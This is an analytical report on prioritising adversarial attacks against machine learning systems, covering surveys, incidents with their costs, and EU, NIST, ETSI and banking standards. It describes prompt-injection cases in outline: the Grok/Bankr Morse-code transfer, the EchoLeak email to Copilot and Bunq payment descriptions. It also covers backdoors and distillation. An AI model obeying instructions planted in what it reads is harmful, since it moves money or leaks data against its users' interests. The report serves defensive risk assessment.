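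Those percentages include 68 people who left at least one of the four questions blank. Among the 203 who answered all four, about 44% let outsiders query the model and see its outputs, and about a third gave no access.

Training data was harder to reach. Of all respondents, 71.6% said outsiders could not access it and 6.6% said it was public. The table shows how many of the respondents' systems gave outsiders the access that each attack requires.

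| Attack | What an outsider must reach | Share of respondents' systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White-box evasion | Inputs and parameters | 4.1% |
| Backdoor planted in the company's own training data | Training data, and later the inputs | 4.7% |
| Black-box evasion | Inputs, without the parameters | 34.6% |
| Model extraction or membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 35% to 37%, depending on the attack |

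Researchers also assume that an attacker can do a lot with that access. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers covered by a review that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison, the attacker tampers with 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three with more. Most respondents took either none of their data or a large share of it from public sources, and at most 10.7% took between 10% and 30%.

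Most papers on black-box evasion needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. More than a third allowed no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% had no limit. The researchers' comparison gives too little weight to systems with no limit, because those systems are also open to an attack that needs 500 queries.

Even with enough queries, the attack may fail. Researchers have reported success rates above 95% for black-box attacks on image classifiers. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* argues that such attacks are less effective against commercial cloud services, and attributes the inflated results to several common mistakes in the experiments.

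Attackers may not need the mathematical methods that fill the research literature. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found no case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, in which somebody had used these methods. (A gradient measures how each small change to an input would shift the model's output.)

They then obtained data on roughly 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the team found tricks that phishers had been using for decades.

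Companies also rarely rely on a single model. At Facebook, spam has to get past several layers that mix machine learning with other methods, and the first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. The system combines the results of different layers and delays its response, so spammers get little feedback to learn from.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to systems that detect network intruders. Outsiders cannot see such a model's gradients, and its owners did not design it to answer outside queries. Its features also depend on each other, so an attacker cannot change one without affecting others.

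The last part of the sceptical case is that a defence can cost more than it saves. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare an ordinary model with a robust one, meaning a model that an attacker cannot easily manipulate. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust and *p* the share of predictions that are attacks. An ordinary error costs *c*ₙ and an error caused by an attacker costs *c*ₐ. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

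*p* × *c*ₐ × (*A* − *z*) = (1 − *p*) × *c*ₙ × *z*

The left side is what the company saves when attacks stop working, and the right side is what it loses through extra mistakes on normal inputs. If both kinds of error cost the same, the equation simplifies to *z* = *p* × *A*. For a model with 95% accuracy facing attacks in 1% of its predictions, the break-even drop in accuracy is 0.95 percentage points, so a robust model with less than 94.05% accuracy would do more harm than good.

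The calculation favors the robust model, because it assumes that every attack on the ordinary one succeeds. It also leaves out training, which can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation for a robust model. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build one. To improve security, they recommend changing the system around the model instead, and point out that cryptographic signatures can reduce the risk of poisoning.

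### Weak points in the sceptical case

The evidence on phishing supports a narrower conclusion than the sceptics need. The phishers in Apruzzese and colleagues' study were carrying out evasion attacks, using old tricks instead of gradients. If crude methods work, a company can reasonably skip an expensive defence against sophisticated ones, but it still has to test its systems against crude ones. The team could also see only the pages that the detector was unsure about, so a page that fooled it completely would not have been in the sample. The researchers are open about not knowing whether real attackers compute gradients, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)".

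An attacker can get far without advanced mathematics. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last, so the attack with more queries may well have taken less work, and a criminal in a hurry would probably prefer it.

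The access figures are also less reassuring than they appear, because Grosse and colleagues found no significant relationship between respondents' knowledge of AI security and how much access outsiders had. Companies seem to have restricted access for other reasons, perhaps because the product didn't need outside access. That protection could disappear as soon as a sales team decides to offer the model to customers.

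Respondents could report only the access they knew about, and the researchers warn that the real exposure may be higher. An attacker without access to a company's training data may be able to change it at the source. Of the respondents who said outsiders could not access their training data, roughly four in ten used some data from public sources, and about one in six got more than half of their data that way. An attacker would still have to control the right part of the public data, which is much harder than editing a random web page. But some published attacks alter less than 3% of the training data.

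Third-party models give attackers another route. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned a third-party model, meaning they trained it further on their own data, and only about a quarter used no third-party models. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a widely used model doesn't need access to any buyer's data. If the original model is public, an attacker can also study its parameters and prepare inputs that may fool the fine-tuned version. The 4.1% figure for white-box evasion does not include this possibility.

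The result of Raff and colleagues' formula depends heavily on the numbers a company puts into it, as they acknowledge. An attack may cost a lender more than an ordinary error, because a borrower who receives a loan by mistake may repay it, while a fraudster may move the money to a country where the lender can't recover it. If an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error and attacks still make up 1% of predictions, the acceptable loss of accuracy rises from 0.95 to about 8.7 percentage points. If one prediction in 10,000 is an attack, at the same cost, it falls to about 0.1 points. Most companies don't know their attack rate to within a factor of 100, so the formula is better for showing which assumption matters than for settling the question.

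The biggest problem with the sceptical evidence is that it is mostly about older kinds of AI. Grosse and colleagues did their survey in 2023 and did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. This made sense for a study of people who build models, but it left out a kind of user who is now common in business, who connects someone else's model to the company's email and documents without ever having trained one.

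Suppose a company lets an AI agent read its support inbox and issue refunds. Anyone who knows the address can send the agent text, because the company bought it to read messages from strangers. An attacker can write the instructions by hand, without computing gradients, knowing the model's parameters or sending hundreds of queries, and a refund clearly shows that the instructions worked. Apruzzese and colleagues describe attackers who choose the easiest method available, which is a reason to expect prompt injection.

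The cost argument also changes. A company can limit what an agent is allowed to do without retraining the model or making it less accurate. For example, it could require an employee to approve refunds above £50. This makes the agent slower and a bit less useful, but these drawbacks are small compared with the cost of building a robust model, so the result that most companies shouldn't build one has little bearing on whether they should limit their agents.

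### Where low priority still makes sense

The case for giving these attacks low priority is strongest for a model that takes no input from outsiders, learns only from the company's own records and shows its results only to employees. A retailer's sales forecast is a typical example. Employees and contractors could still tamper with the data. The 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues includes a case of workers who sabotaged their labelling. Ordinary access controls and a check for unusual changes in the data are probably enough, unless the forecast drives very large automatic purchases.

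Owners of spam filters, malware scanners and network monitors can also usually postpone defences against gradient-based attacks if these systems hide their outputs and work alongside other defences. But people try to get past such systems every day, so the owners can't postpone testing against simple tricks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* dismisses gradient-based attacks as impractical against network monitors, but describes simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as the most practical attacks and trivially easy to generate.

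The case for giving these attacks low priority is weaker when outsiders can query the model freely, as with a credit-scoring service. Both extraction and membership inference then become possible. Extraction matters if a copy of the model would be worth having, and membership inference matters if the training data is sensitive. A limit on queries is easy to add and will make many of these attacks harder, so companies that run such a service should at least know whether it has a limit.

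The argument for giving these attacks low priority fails for an agent that reads outside text and can spend money, send messages or retrieve confidential records. Outsiders already have the access they need to attack it, and the harm can go well beyond a wrong answer. An assistant that can only summarise public web pages is a much smaller concern. A company short of time should start with the agents that have the most permissions, and it may find that some of those permissions are not needed.

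## Recorded attacks and what they cost

Attackers have exploited AI systems outside the laboratory, and some published cases include an amount of money. Reports of "AI attacks" are easy to misread because they mix three kinds of case. In a confirmed attack, someone targeted an AI system and a victim lost something. In a demonstration, researchers showed that a weakness is real, but there is no known victim. A mislabelled case is an ordinary breach or accident that people call an AI incident because AI was somehow involved. Only confirmed attacks provide evidence about losses, although a demonstration can help a company find the same weakness in its own systems.

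### Confirmed attacks

Prosecutors in Shanghai charged two people surnamed Wu and Zhou over a tax fraud that depended on getting past face recognition. According to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the pair had been operating since 2018. They bought high-definition photographs and personal information on the black market and turned the photographs into videos of faces nodding and blinking. They then fed these to a government-run tax platform in place of live video from the phone's camera. The platform accepted the faces, which allowed a shell company to issue fake tax invoices to its clients.

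The fraudsters had no more access to the model than any taxpayer with a phone. The face matching arguably worked, since the videos showed the right faces, but the check for a live person in front of the camera failed. This still counts as evasion, and AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, classifies it similarly.

The invoices had a face value of 500 million yuan (US$76.2 million), but the South China Morning Post gives the fraudsters' own takings only as "millions of yuan". Later accounts treated the face value as the proceeds. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* reported that the pair allegedly "netted" the whole amount, and the AVID entry says they collected $77 million. A fake invoice records a payment that never happened. The tax lost is probably a fraction of the face value, and a client is unlikely to pay more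 for an invoice than it saves in tax.

The authorities responded by prosecuting. 袁 (2021), covering a press conference by the same district's prosecutors for the Shanghai outlet Xinmin, describes what appears to be the same case. The people who made the videos had also helped others get past checks in apps for government services, security, payments and shopping, so the total harm includes victims whom nobody has counted.

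The clearest theft by prompt injection involves Bankr, a service that lets users trade cryptocurrency by giving an AI plain-language instructions. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its bot, including that of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* describes how an attacker posted a message in Morse code, which Grok decoded in a public reply. The decoded text was a transfer command addressed to Bankr's bot, which carried it out and sent about $200,000 in tokens from Grok's wallet to a stranger's.

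The attacker had only the access that any X user has. The damage was possible because the wallet held a membership token that gave it wider transfer rights, which the attacker had noticed beforehand. Bankr's developer said that 80% of the money had come back and that the attacker might keep the rest (about $40,000) as an informal reward for finding the flaw. It is less clear whose money it was, since the developer also said that neither Bankr's staff nor xAI's controlled the wallet.

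Bankr then blocked its bot from acting on Grok's replies. An earlier version of the bot had the same block, but the developers had not carried it over to the latest version. A company that repeated its security tests before each release would probably have noticed that the block was missing.

On 19 May 2026, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. It halted all transactions and promised to repay its users, according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026). The size of the loss is uncertain. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) puts it at $170,000 or more, while Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, traced $440,000 to three wallets he linked to the attacker.

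The cause is uncertain too. The loss is confirmed, but an attack on an AI system is only the most likely explanation. Yu Xian blamed the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot and thought prompt injection was part of the method. But he was quoting a reply from Bankr's own account, which users also tag to give the bot commands, so the bot may have written the explanation. One victim saw no sign of a strange login and suspected that the attacker had obtained the private keys another way. Bankr told users to check their devices for malware. The Merkle's account also mentions Morse code, but that detail may come from the separate theft from Grok's wallet.

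Model extraction has produced the largest figures of any attack, but none of them measure financial loss. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying the abilities of its Claude models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax.

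The attackers could do the copying from ordinary customer accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so they went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. A single question could look harmless, and Anthropic detected the campaign only when it compared traffic across hundreds of accounts. It caught MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

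Anthropic responded with new detection tools, stricter checks on the kinds of account that attackers used most, and warnings to other AI companies, but the copying continued. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts in about six weeks (Kundu, *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, 2026). By September, it had attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges made between May and July, and had accused at least seven Chinese laboratories in all (Infobae, *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto*, 2026). The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them could count some exchanges twice.

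Customers of the copying companies may also have been harmed. According to Infobae, Moonshot forwarded about 300,000 of its users' requests to Claude in ten days and showed the users Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. Anthropic said some of the exchanges it observed contained sensitive information from individuals and multinational companies (Exame, *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização*, 2026). A business using Kimi could have had its data sent to a second AI company without knowing it.

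None of these accounts gives Anthropic's loss. Its letter to the senators referred to "hundreds of billions of dollars" of American investment turned into a subsidy for competitors, but that figure describes the industry's spending rather than the cost of the copying. Anthropic presumably earned something from the accounts that paid. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) explains that resellers also rely on free sign-up credits, so other accounts may have cost Anthropic money. The main loss would be customers who chose a cheaper model that was good only because of the copying, and it is hard to see how anyone could count them.

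The case belongs with the confirmed attacks because the victim has described it in detail and the FBI and two other US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies on 8 September. Caution is still warranted, because Anthropic's attributions rest largely on its own account records and it used its February announcement to argue for export controls. Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic* reports that four of the accused companies did not respond to CNBC's requests for comment. Fortune (2026) also notes a dispute over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

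### Demonstrations without a known victim

Researchers showed in 2025 that an outsider could use a weakness known as EchoLeak to get confidential information out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's email and documents. Infostart's *Rejtett parancsokkal is vezérelhető a mesterséges intelligencia, és súlyosak a következmények* (2026) explains that the attack started with one prepared email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the assistant could retrieve the email as a relevant source and follow the instructions hidden in it. The employee did not have to click a link or open an attachment.

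To exploit EchoLeak, an attacker needed only the employee's email address, and what could leak depended on what Copilot was allowed to read. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public list of software flaws, and the US government's vulnerability database rates its possible effect on confidentiality as high. That rating describes what could happen on an affected system and is not evidence that anyone stole anything, so EchoLeak counts as a demonstration.

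A weakness in a banking app was even cheaper to exploit. Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, has an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test in which their company, Blue41, sent a customer two euro cents with instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could deliver a convincing phishing message inside the bank's app.

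Bunq had hired, or at least accepted help from, a tester, and the published account reports no victim. The account is also an advertisement, since Blue41 sells protection for AI agents. The weakness is still believable, because any stranger can fill in the payment description for the price of a transfer. A bank with such an assistant could check for the same problem in an afternoon.

Demonstrations of this kind have become common. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. This shows how often researchers succeed against targets they expect to break. Criminals may be catching up. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that they are developing tools to use against AI agents, though tools still in development are not evidence of losses.

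### Ordinary breaches and accidents

In March 2026, the security firm Codewall described how its AI agent had broken into Lilli, an internal AI platform that more than 43,000 McKinsey employees use. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*, the agent gained full access to a database with 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files. It used SQL injection, which programmers have known how to prevent for decades.

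The intruder used AI, and the database served an AI product, but the flaw was an ordinary security flaw and the intruder did not exploit anything a model had learned. The intrusion could have become an attack on an AI system, because the database also held Lilli's system prompts, and somebody with write access could have changed how Lilli answered thousands of consultants.

McKinsey fixed the flaws within a day of hearing about them. Its outside investigators found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data. The analyst Edward Kiledjian thought the vulnerability was probably serious, but that Codewall, which sells automated attack testing, had overstated what it had demonstrated by blurring the difference between being able to reach data and taking it. The most dramatic numbers in the story therefore describe what was in the database, and none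 corresponds to a known loss.

Theft of access codes causes similar confusion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's codes for paid AI services from its software suppliers. One of them used a stolen code for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The company may well have faced a large AI bill and an awkward investigation, but the crime was credential theft, as it would have been if the codes had opened a payroll system.

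Some losses happen without an attacker. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report in which a financial company's AI agent found a corrupted record while correcting the company's accounts. The agent repeatedly tried to repair it, making more than 15,000 paid requests in under an hour, which led to about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions. A spending limit would have stopped the agent, and would also limit the damage if an attacker caused the same behaviour on purpose. The case is a good reason to set such a limit, but it should not be counted as an attack.

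### What incident databases include

Readers who want more cases will probably turn to ATLAS, in which MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, catalogues methods for attacking AI systems. Its case studies include both real attacks and tests, so counting them all would count tests as attacks. PromptRiskDB republishes the records with labels that distinguish the two. Its record *Consumer Hardware* labels the Shanghai fraud an "incident", while *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* labels MITRE's own test of a commercial face-recognition service an "exercise".

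The mixture goes back to ATLAS's early days. Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, a copy of an early list, has 11 entries, including the Shanghai fraud, the poisoning of Microsoft's Tay, a bypass of the security company Cylance's malware detector, and MITRE's face-recognition test. It also includes a "misconfiguration" at the face-recognition company Clearview AI, which sounds like an ordinary security mistake. Companies that sell defences also supply cases. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes an ATLAS study of identity checks, which was based on a scenario that the biometric firm iProov developed and ran in a test environment.

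These records help explain how an attack works. ATLAS breaks the Shanghai fraud into steps, from obtaining the photographs to sending the invoices. A company with a similar identity check can compare each step with its own system. For the last step, PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* lists the impact as "financial harm" but gives no amount.

AVID's entry on the same fraud has fields for the type of attack, the stage at which it happened and the organisation using the system, but none for the cost or for how many other organisations use a similar system. The only amount it gives is the mistaken $77 million in the description. AVID labels the entry as an ATLAS case study, so a researcher who added the two databases together would count the fraud twice.

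Dates can also mislead. The fraud began in 2018, but ATLAS dates it 1 January 2020, and AVID published its entry in 2023. A chart of attacks per year built from such dates would partly show when people wrote the records. The AI Incident Database, where Apruzzese and colleagues looked for mathematical attacks, also includes unintentional failures.

### Why the cases do not give a yearly rate

A company that wants to know its chance of being attacked needs a base rate, meaning the share of comparable systems that suffer an attack in a year. For car theft, an insurer can divide the number of cars stolen by the number registered. For AI systems, both the number attacked and the total number are missing.

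Let *N* be the true number of attacks in a year, *d* the share that victims detect and *r* the share of detected attacks that become public. The number in the public record, *n*, is then

*n* = *N* × *d* × *r*

As an invented example, suppose five attacks become public in a year. If victims detect half of all attacks and 40% of those become public, there were 25 attacks. If victims detect only 5% and 5% of those become public, there were 2,000. If there are between 10,000 and a million exposed systems and none is attacked more than once, the yearly chance of an attack on a single system is between 0.0025% and 20%, a range wide enough that a company could use it to justify almost any budget.

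These attacks are hard to detect. An employee whose assistant leaked a document through an attack like EchoLeak would have seen an ordinary answer to an ordinary question. Anthropic could spot copying because it runs the service, sees all the traffic and employs people to look for patterns. A lender that offers credit scores through an online interface may have nobody to look for them.

The share of attacks that becomes public is probably low, and it certainly varies between kinds of attack. Businesses often have no duty to disclose an attack on a model, and a bank can quietly repay a handful of customers. Cryptocurrency thefts are harder to hide because anyone can look up transfers on a public ledger, which is how an outside researcher could follow the money from Bankr. This may be why the recorded prompt injection losses come from cryptocurrency. The Shanghai fraud became public because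 prosecutors brought a case, and Anthropic had political reasons to publicise the copying. Anthropic also says that it chose the most notable cases for its September report and that they are not typical.

There is also no agreed unit for counting attacks. Exame describes DeepSeek's activity as more than 12 million distillation "attacks" in 14 days, while Infobae describes the same 12 million as question-and-answer exchanges. The whole campaign could equally count as one attack. If companies use different units when a survey asks how many attacks they suffered, their answers could differ by a factor of millions.

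Intent also makes it difficult to decide what counts as an attack. Infostart reports that Jason Gibson, a history professor, hid an instruction in white text in an online exam, telling any AI that read it to mention Madagascar. The reference appeared in the answers of 32 of his 35 students. Technically this is indirect prompt injection, but Gibson wanted to catch students who were using AI. Companies face the opposite problem when a model makes an expensive mistake and nobody can tell whether someone provoked it. The 139 practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' study described five attacks, two of which were errors in autonomous vehicles with this uncertainty.

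### Frequency, typical loss and worst loss

For a company that sells access to a leading AI model, extraction is frequent. Anthropic reported large campaigns in February, June and September 2026, and OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts, according to Adevărul. Jacob Klein, who runs threat intelligence at Anthropic, told CNBC that extraction was very hard to stop completely. For other businesses, the recorded cases show only that evasion and prompt injection happen and can succeed. Neither these cases nor success rates from tests show whether one company in ten or one in ten thousand should expect an attack this year.

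The published amounts are also too few for an average, and most do not measure what a reader would assume.

| Case | Published figure | What the figure measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shanghai tax fraud | US$76.2 million | Face value of the fake invoices |
| Theft from Grok's wallet | About $200,000 | Value of the tokens taken, before 80% came back |
| Bankr's 14 wallets | $170,000 or more | Estimated loss, with the cause unsettled |
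| Copying of Claude | More than 151 million exchanges for Alibaba alone | Questions and answers, with no value in money |
| EchoLeak and Bunq | None | No known victim |
| Accounting agent | About $50,000 | Charges from an accident |

Only the two thefts through Bankr provide a usable loss figure for an attack on a business's AI system, and the second may have had another cause. Bankr is a small platform that let an AI move money without human approval. The thefts show that losses of tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars are possible, but not that they are typical. IBM gives an average of $6 million for model inversion but names no cases that an outsider could check.

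It is even harder to establish which attack caused the worst loss. The largest figure is $76.2 million for the Shanghai fraud, but the actual loss was probably well below that. The copying of Claude could have cost more than all the other cases combined, or fairly little if most customers of the companies that copied it could never have bought Claude.

A conventional cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which began in August 2025, stopped its production lines until mid-October and cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, according to Uren. No confirmed attack on an AI system has a documented loss close to that. A manager choosing between protecting the factory network and a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours should protect the network. The comparison is less useful for agents that can make payments, because they are new and their worst recorded loss depends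 on how much money people have trusted them with so far.

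## What standards and laws require organisations to assess

Few companies would test their AI systems against attack because of the losses recorded so far, but a law, a regulator or a large customer might persuade them to. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires protection against attacks for some systems. Elsewhere, companies mostly have voluntary guidance, which a customer can make binding by writing it into a contract.

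### The EU AI Act

The Act's most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score consumers for credit. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

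The European Commission's *Article 15*, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, contains the duty to protect against attacks. The duty concerns how a high-risk system is "designed and developed", so most of the work falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, also lists deployers, the organisations that use the system. A bank that builds and uses its own credit-scoring model is both a provider and a deployer.

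High-risk systems must be resilient against outsiders who try to change how they are used, what they output or how well they perform. The article lists data poisoning, poisoning of pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". It doesn't mention prompt injection, but an attacker who injects a prompt is trying to change the system's output, so the general duty should cover it.

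A provider has to assess its own risks before it can tell what the law requires, because security measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" and measures against the named attacks are compulsory only "where appropriate". This spares companies from paying for defences they don't need, but a company that has never looked for attacks could conclude that it needs very few defences. The article sets no maximum success rate for attacks and no minimum amount of testing, and it doesn't rank the attacks by importance.

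The word "robustness" can also mislead, because in Article 15 it mostly means coping with errors and faults, with attacks covered under cybersecurity, while researchers often use it for both. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model's outputs can change unexpectedly for adversarial or non-adversarial reasons. A supplier that calls its model "robust" may mean that it copes with blurry scans or that it withstood attempts to fool it, so a buyer should ask which.

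As evidence, the provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The requirements for high-risk systems also include technical documentation, record-keeping and information for deployers, according to the Act's preamble as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Fraunhofer FOKUS suggests yes-or-no checks, such as whether the company has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A company could answer yes to that check whether it had tested for an afternoon or a month.

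The Act also leaves out some of the systems most exposed to attack. An online shop's agent that reads customers' emails and issues refunds would probably not count as high-risk, because the category mainly covers systems that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and a fraudulent refund mostly costs the shop money. The shop could therefore comply with Article 15 without assessing the agent.

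### NIST's framework and its draft profile

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary guidance on using AI responsibly. For cybersecurity, it refers readers to NIST's other frameworks. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks in more detail and notes that NIST is revising the 2023 framework.

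The profile is based on NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which lists 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve, such as an up-to-date inventory of software. Megas and colleagues go through the list and note what changes when an organisation uses AI. Their advice is for any organisation that uses AI, whether it builds or buys the technology. Organisations don't have to follow the advice or prove that they have.

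NIST's Cyber AI Profile is still a draft. NIST planned to release a fuller version in 2026, after a comment period that ended on 30 January. In August, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* that a January workshop would inform the next draft. That month, the NIST web page for another report, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026), also listed the profile as a draft. A company that refers to the profile in a contract should therefore specify the version.

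The draft treats protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI as three separate areas. A company could use the same division to find out how much of its "AI security" budget protects its own models. In each area, Megas and colleagues give every outcome a priority from 1 (most urgent) to 3. They call this "a subjective exercise" based on expertise and observations in the field.

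For protecting AI systems, Megas and colleagues give a 1 to finding vulnerabilities, identifying threats and recording how likely and harmful each threat is. They give a 3 to using that information to decide which risks to deal with first, and to learning from security tests. They define a 3 as generally important but less urgent, and say that standard cybersecurity practices apply to both steps.

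That comment is a questionable guide to prioritising. Companies usually rely on records of past incidents and lists of known flaws, but they have few of either for attacks on models. A company that followed the numbers literally could spend months adding threats to a register before deciding what to do about any of them.

Some of the draft's practical advice is more useful than its priorities. Megas and colleagues warn that even a small change to an AI system can introduce risks that nobody can predict without making the change and testing the result. This is a good reason to repeat attack tests after every update. If an attack succeeds, the draft advises reducing the model's access to data, tools and networks, finding the problem in the logs and restoring a stable earlier version. The last two steps are possible only if the company has kept the logs and the earlier version.

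### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government has a voluntary code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI. A newer European standard is based on that code and on guidelines from the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI, a European standards organisation, first published a technical specification, TS 104 223 (*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)*, 2025), in April 2025. The full European standard, EN 304 223, followed in December, and ETSI (2026) announced it on 14 January.

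The standard is for vendors, integrators and operators of AI systems. It excludes systems that academics build only for research. Its 13 principles cover five phases, from secure design to disposal of the model and its data. One principle is to evaluate threats and manage risks, and others cover the supply chain, testing and monitoring. The introduction mentions both indirect prompt injection and data poisoning. A company using the standard is therefore less likely to overlook its email assistant than one that checks only the attacks named in Article 15.

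ETSI also indicates who is primarily responsible for each principle, which could help companies where nobody is sure whose job it is. A companion document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on checking whether a system meets the standard. The principles are ordered by the stages of a system's life, not by how dangerous the attacks are.

No law by itself makes ETSI's standard compulsory. The catalogue entry for its Estonian edition lists no associated EU directive or regulation, so following the standard may not satisfy Article 15. A bank or hospital could still require its suppliers to meet it.

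ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessment. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against it. The certificate applies to the management system, not to any particular model. It is evidence that a supplier has a process for assessing risks, but the supplier's chatbot may still follow instructions in an email from a stranger.

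### Model-risk rules in banking

Banks had rules about models long before chatbots. In the UK, the banking supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, set out its expectations in a 2023 statement on model risk management, SS1/23. It applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. These banks should keep an inventory of their models, sort them into tiers by materiality and complexity, and have people who did not build a model validate it.

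These rules deal mainly with models that are wrong or that staff use for the wrong purpose. A validator could confirm that a credit model predicts defaults accurately without checking whether applicants can manipulate it. Validators already have access to the model and its data, and the authority to challenge its developers, so adding attack tests to their work would probably be easier than setting up a separate team. They might need training or outside help to run these tests.

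The tiers help a bank decide which model to examine first, but they don't rank the attacks on that model. NIST's draft profile could help a bank list the threats, and American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* presents the profile as a complement to existing risk frameworks.

### Buying a model from a supplier

A hypothetical lender in the EU buys a credit-scoring model and runs it on its own servers. Once the high-risk duties apply, Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require the model to be resilient against attacks. The instructions will come with accuracy figures and the other information that the Act requires for deployers, but the lender will have to ask more specific questions to find out how well the model resists attacks.

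Megas and colleagues advise that, before signing a contract, buyers consider how trustworthy the supplier is and how open it is about its data, training and evaluation. They also recommend putting security requirements in the contract and monitoring the supplier's risks afterwards. The table lists questions the lender could ask, based on this advice. Its last two columns are inferences from how the attacks work.

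| What to ask the supplier | What the lender can verify | What stays unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where did the training data come from, and who could change it? | Whether the supplier's records are complete and consistent | Whether somebody poisoned the data without leaving a trace |
| Did you start from another company's model? | Whether the file it received matches the one the supplier released | Whether either model contains a backdoor |
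| Which attacks did you test, with what access, and how many attempts succeeded? | Whether the same attacks work on its own copy | Whether an attack nobody tried would work |
| How will you tell us about changes to the model? | Whether the answers to a saved set of test inputs change after an update | How the update affects other inputs |

A matching file shows only that nobody altered the model after the supplier released it. If somebody planted a backdoor during training, the released model will already contain it, and the file will still match. The lender can look for backdoors, but they are so hard to detect that a clean result is weak evidence that the model has none.

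If the supplier ran the model and sold access to it online, the lender could not inspect the model file and might notice a change only when the scores shifted. The lender should get written permission before testing, because the supplier may mistake a burst of strange queries for a real attack. A large supplier may also refuse to negotiate its standard contract with a small lender or answer detailed questions. The lender could then choose another supplier, or use the model's scores only as guidance for staff who make the final decision.

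The lender has much more control over its own side. It can check who can submit applications, how many queries each person can make, whether applicants see an exact score, and what a high score triggers automatically. These checks don't depend on the supplier's honesty, and they cover much of what an outside attacker needs. If the lender has only a week, it should do them first.

### Who decides which attack comes first

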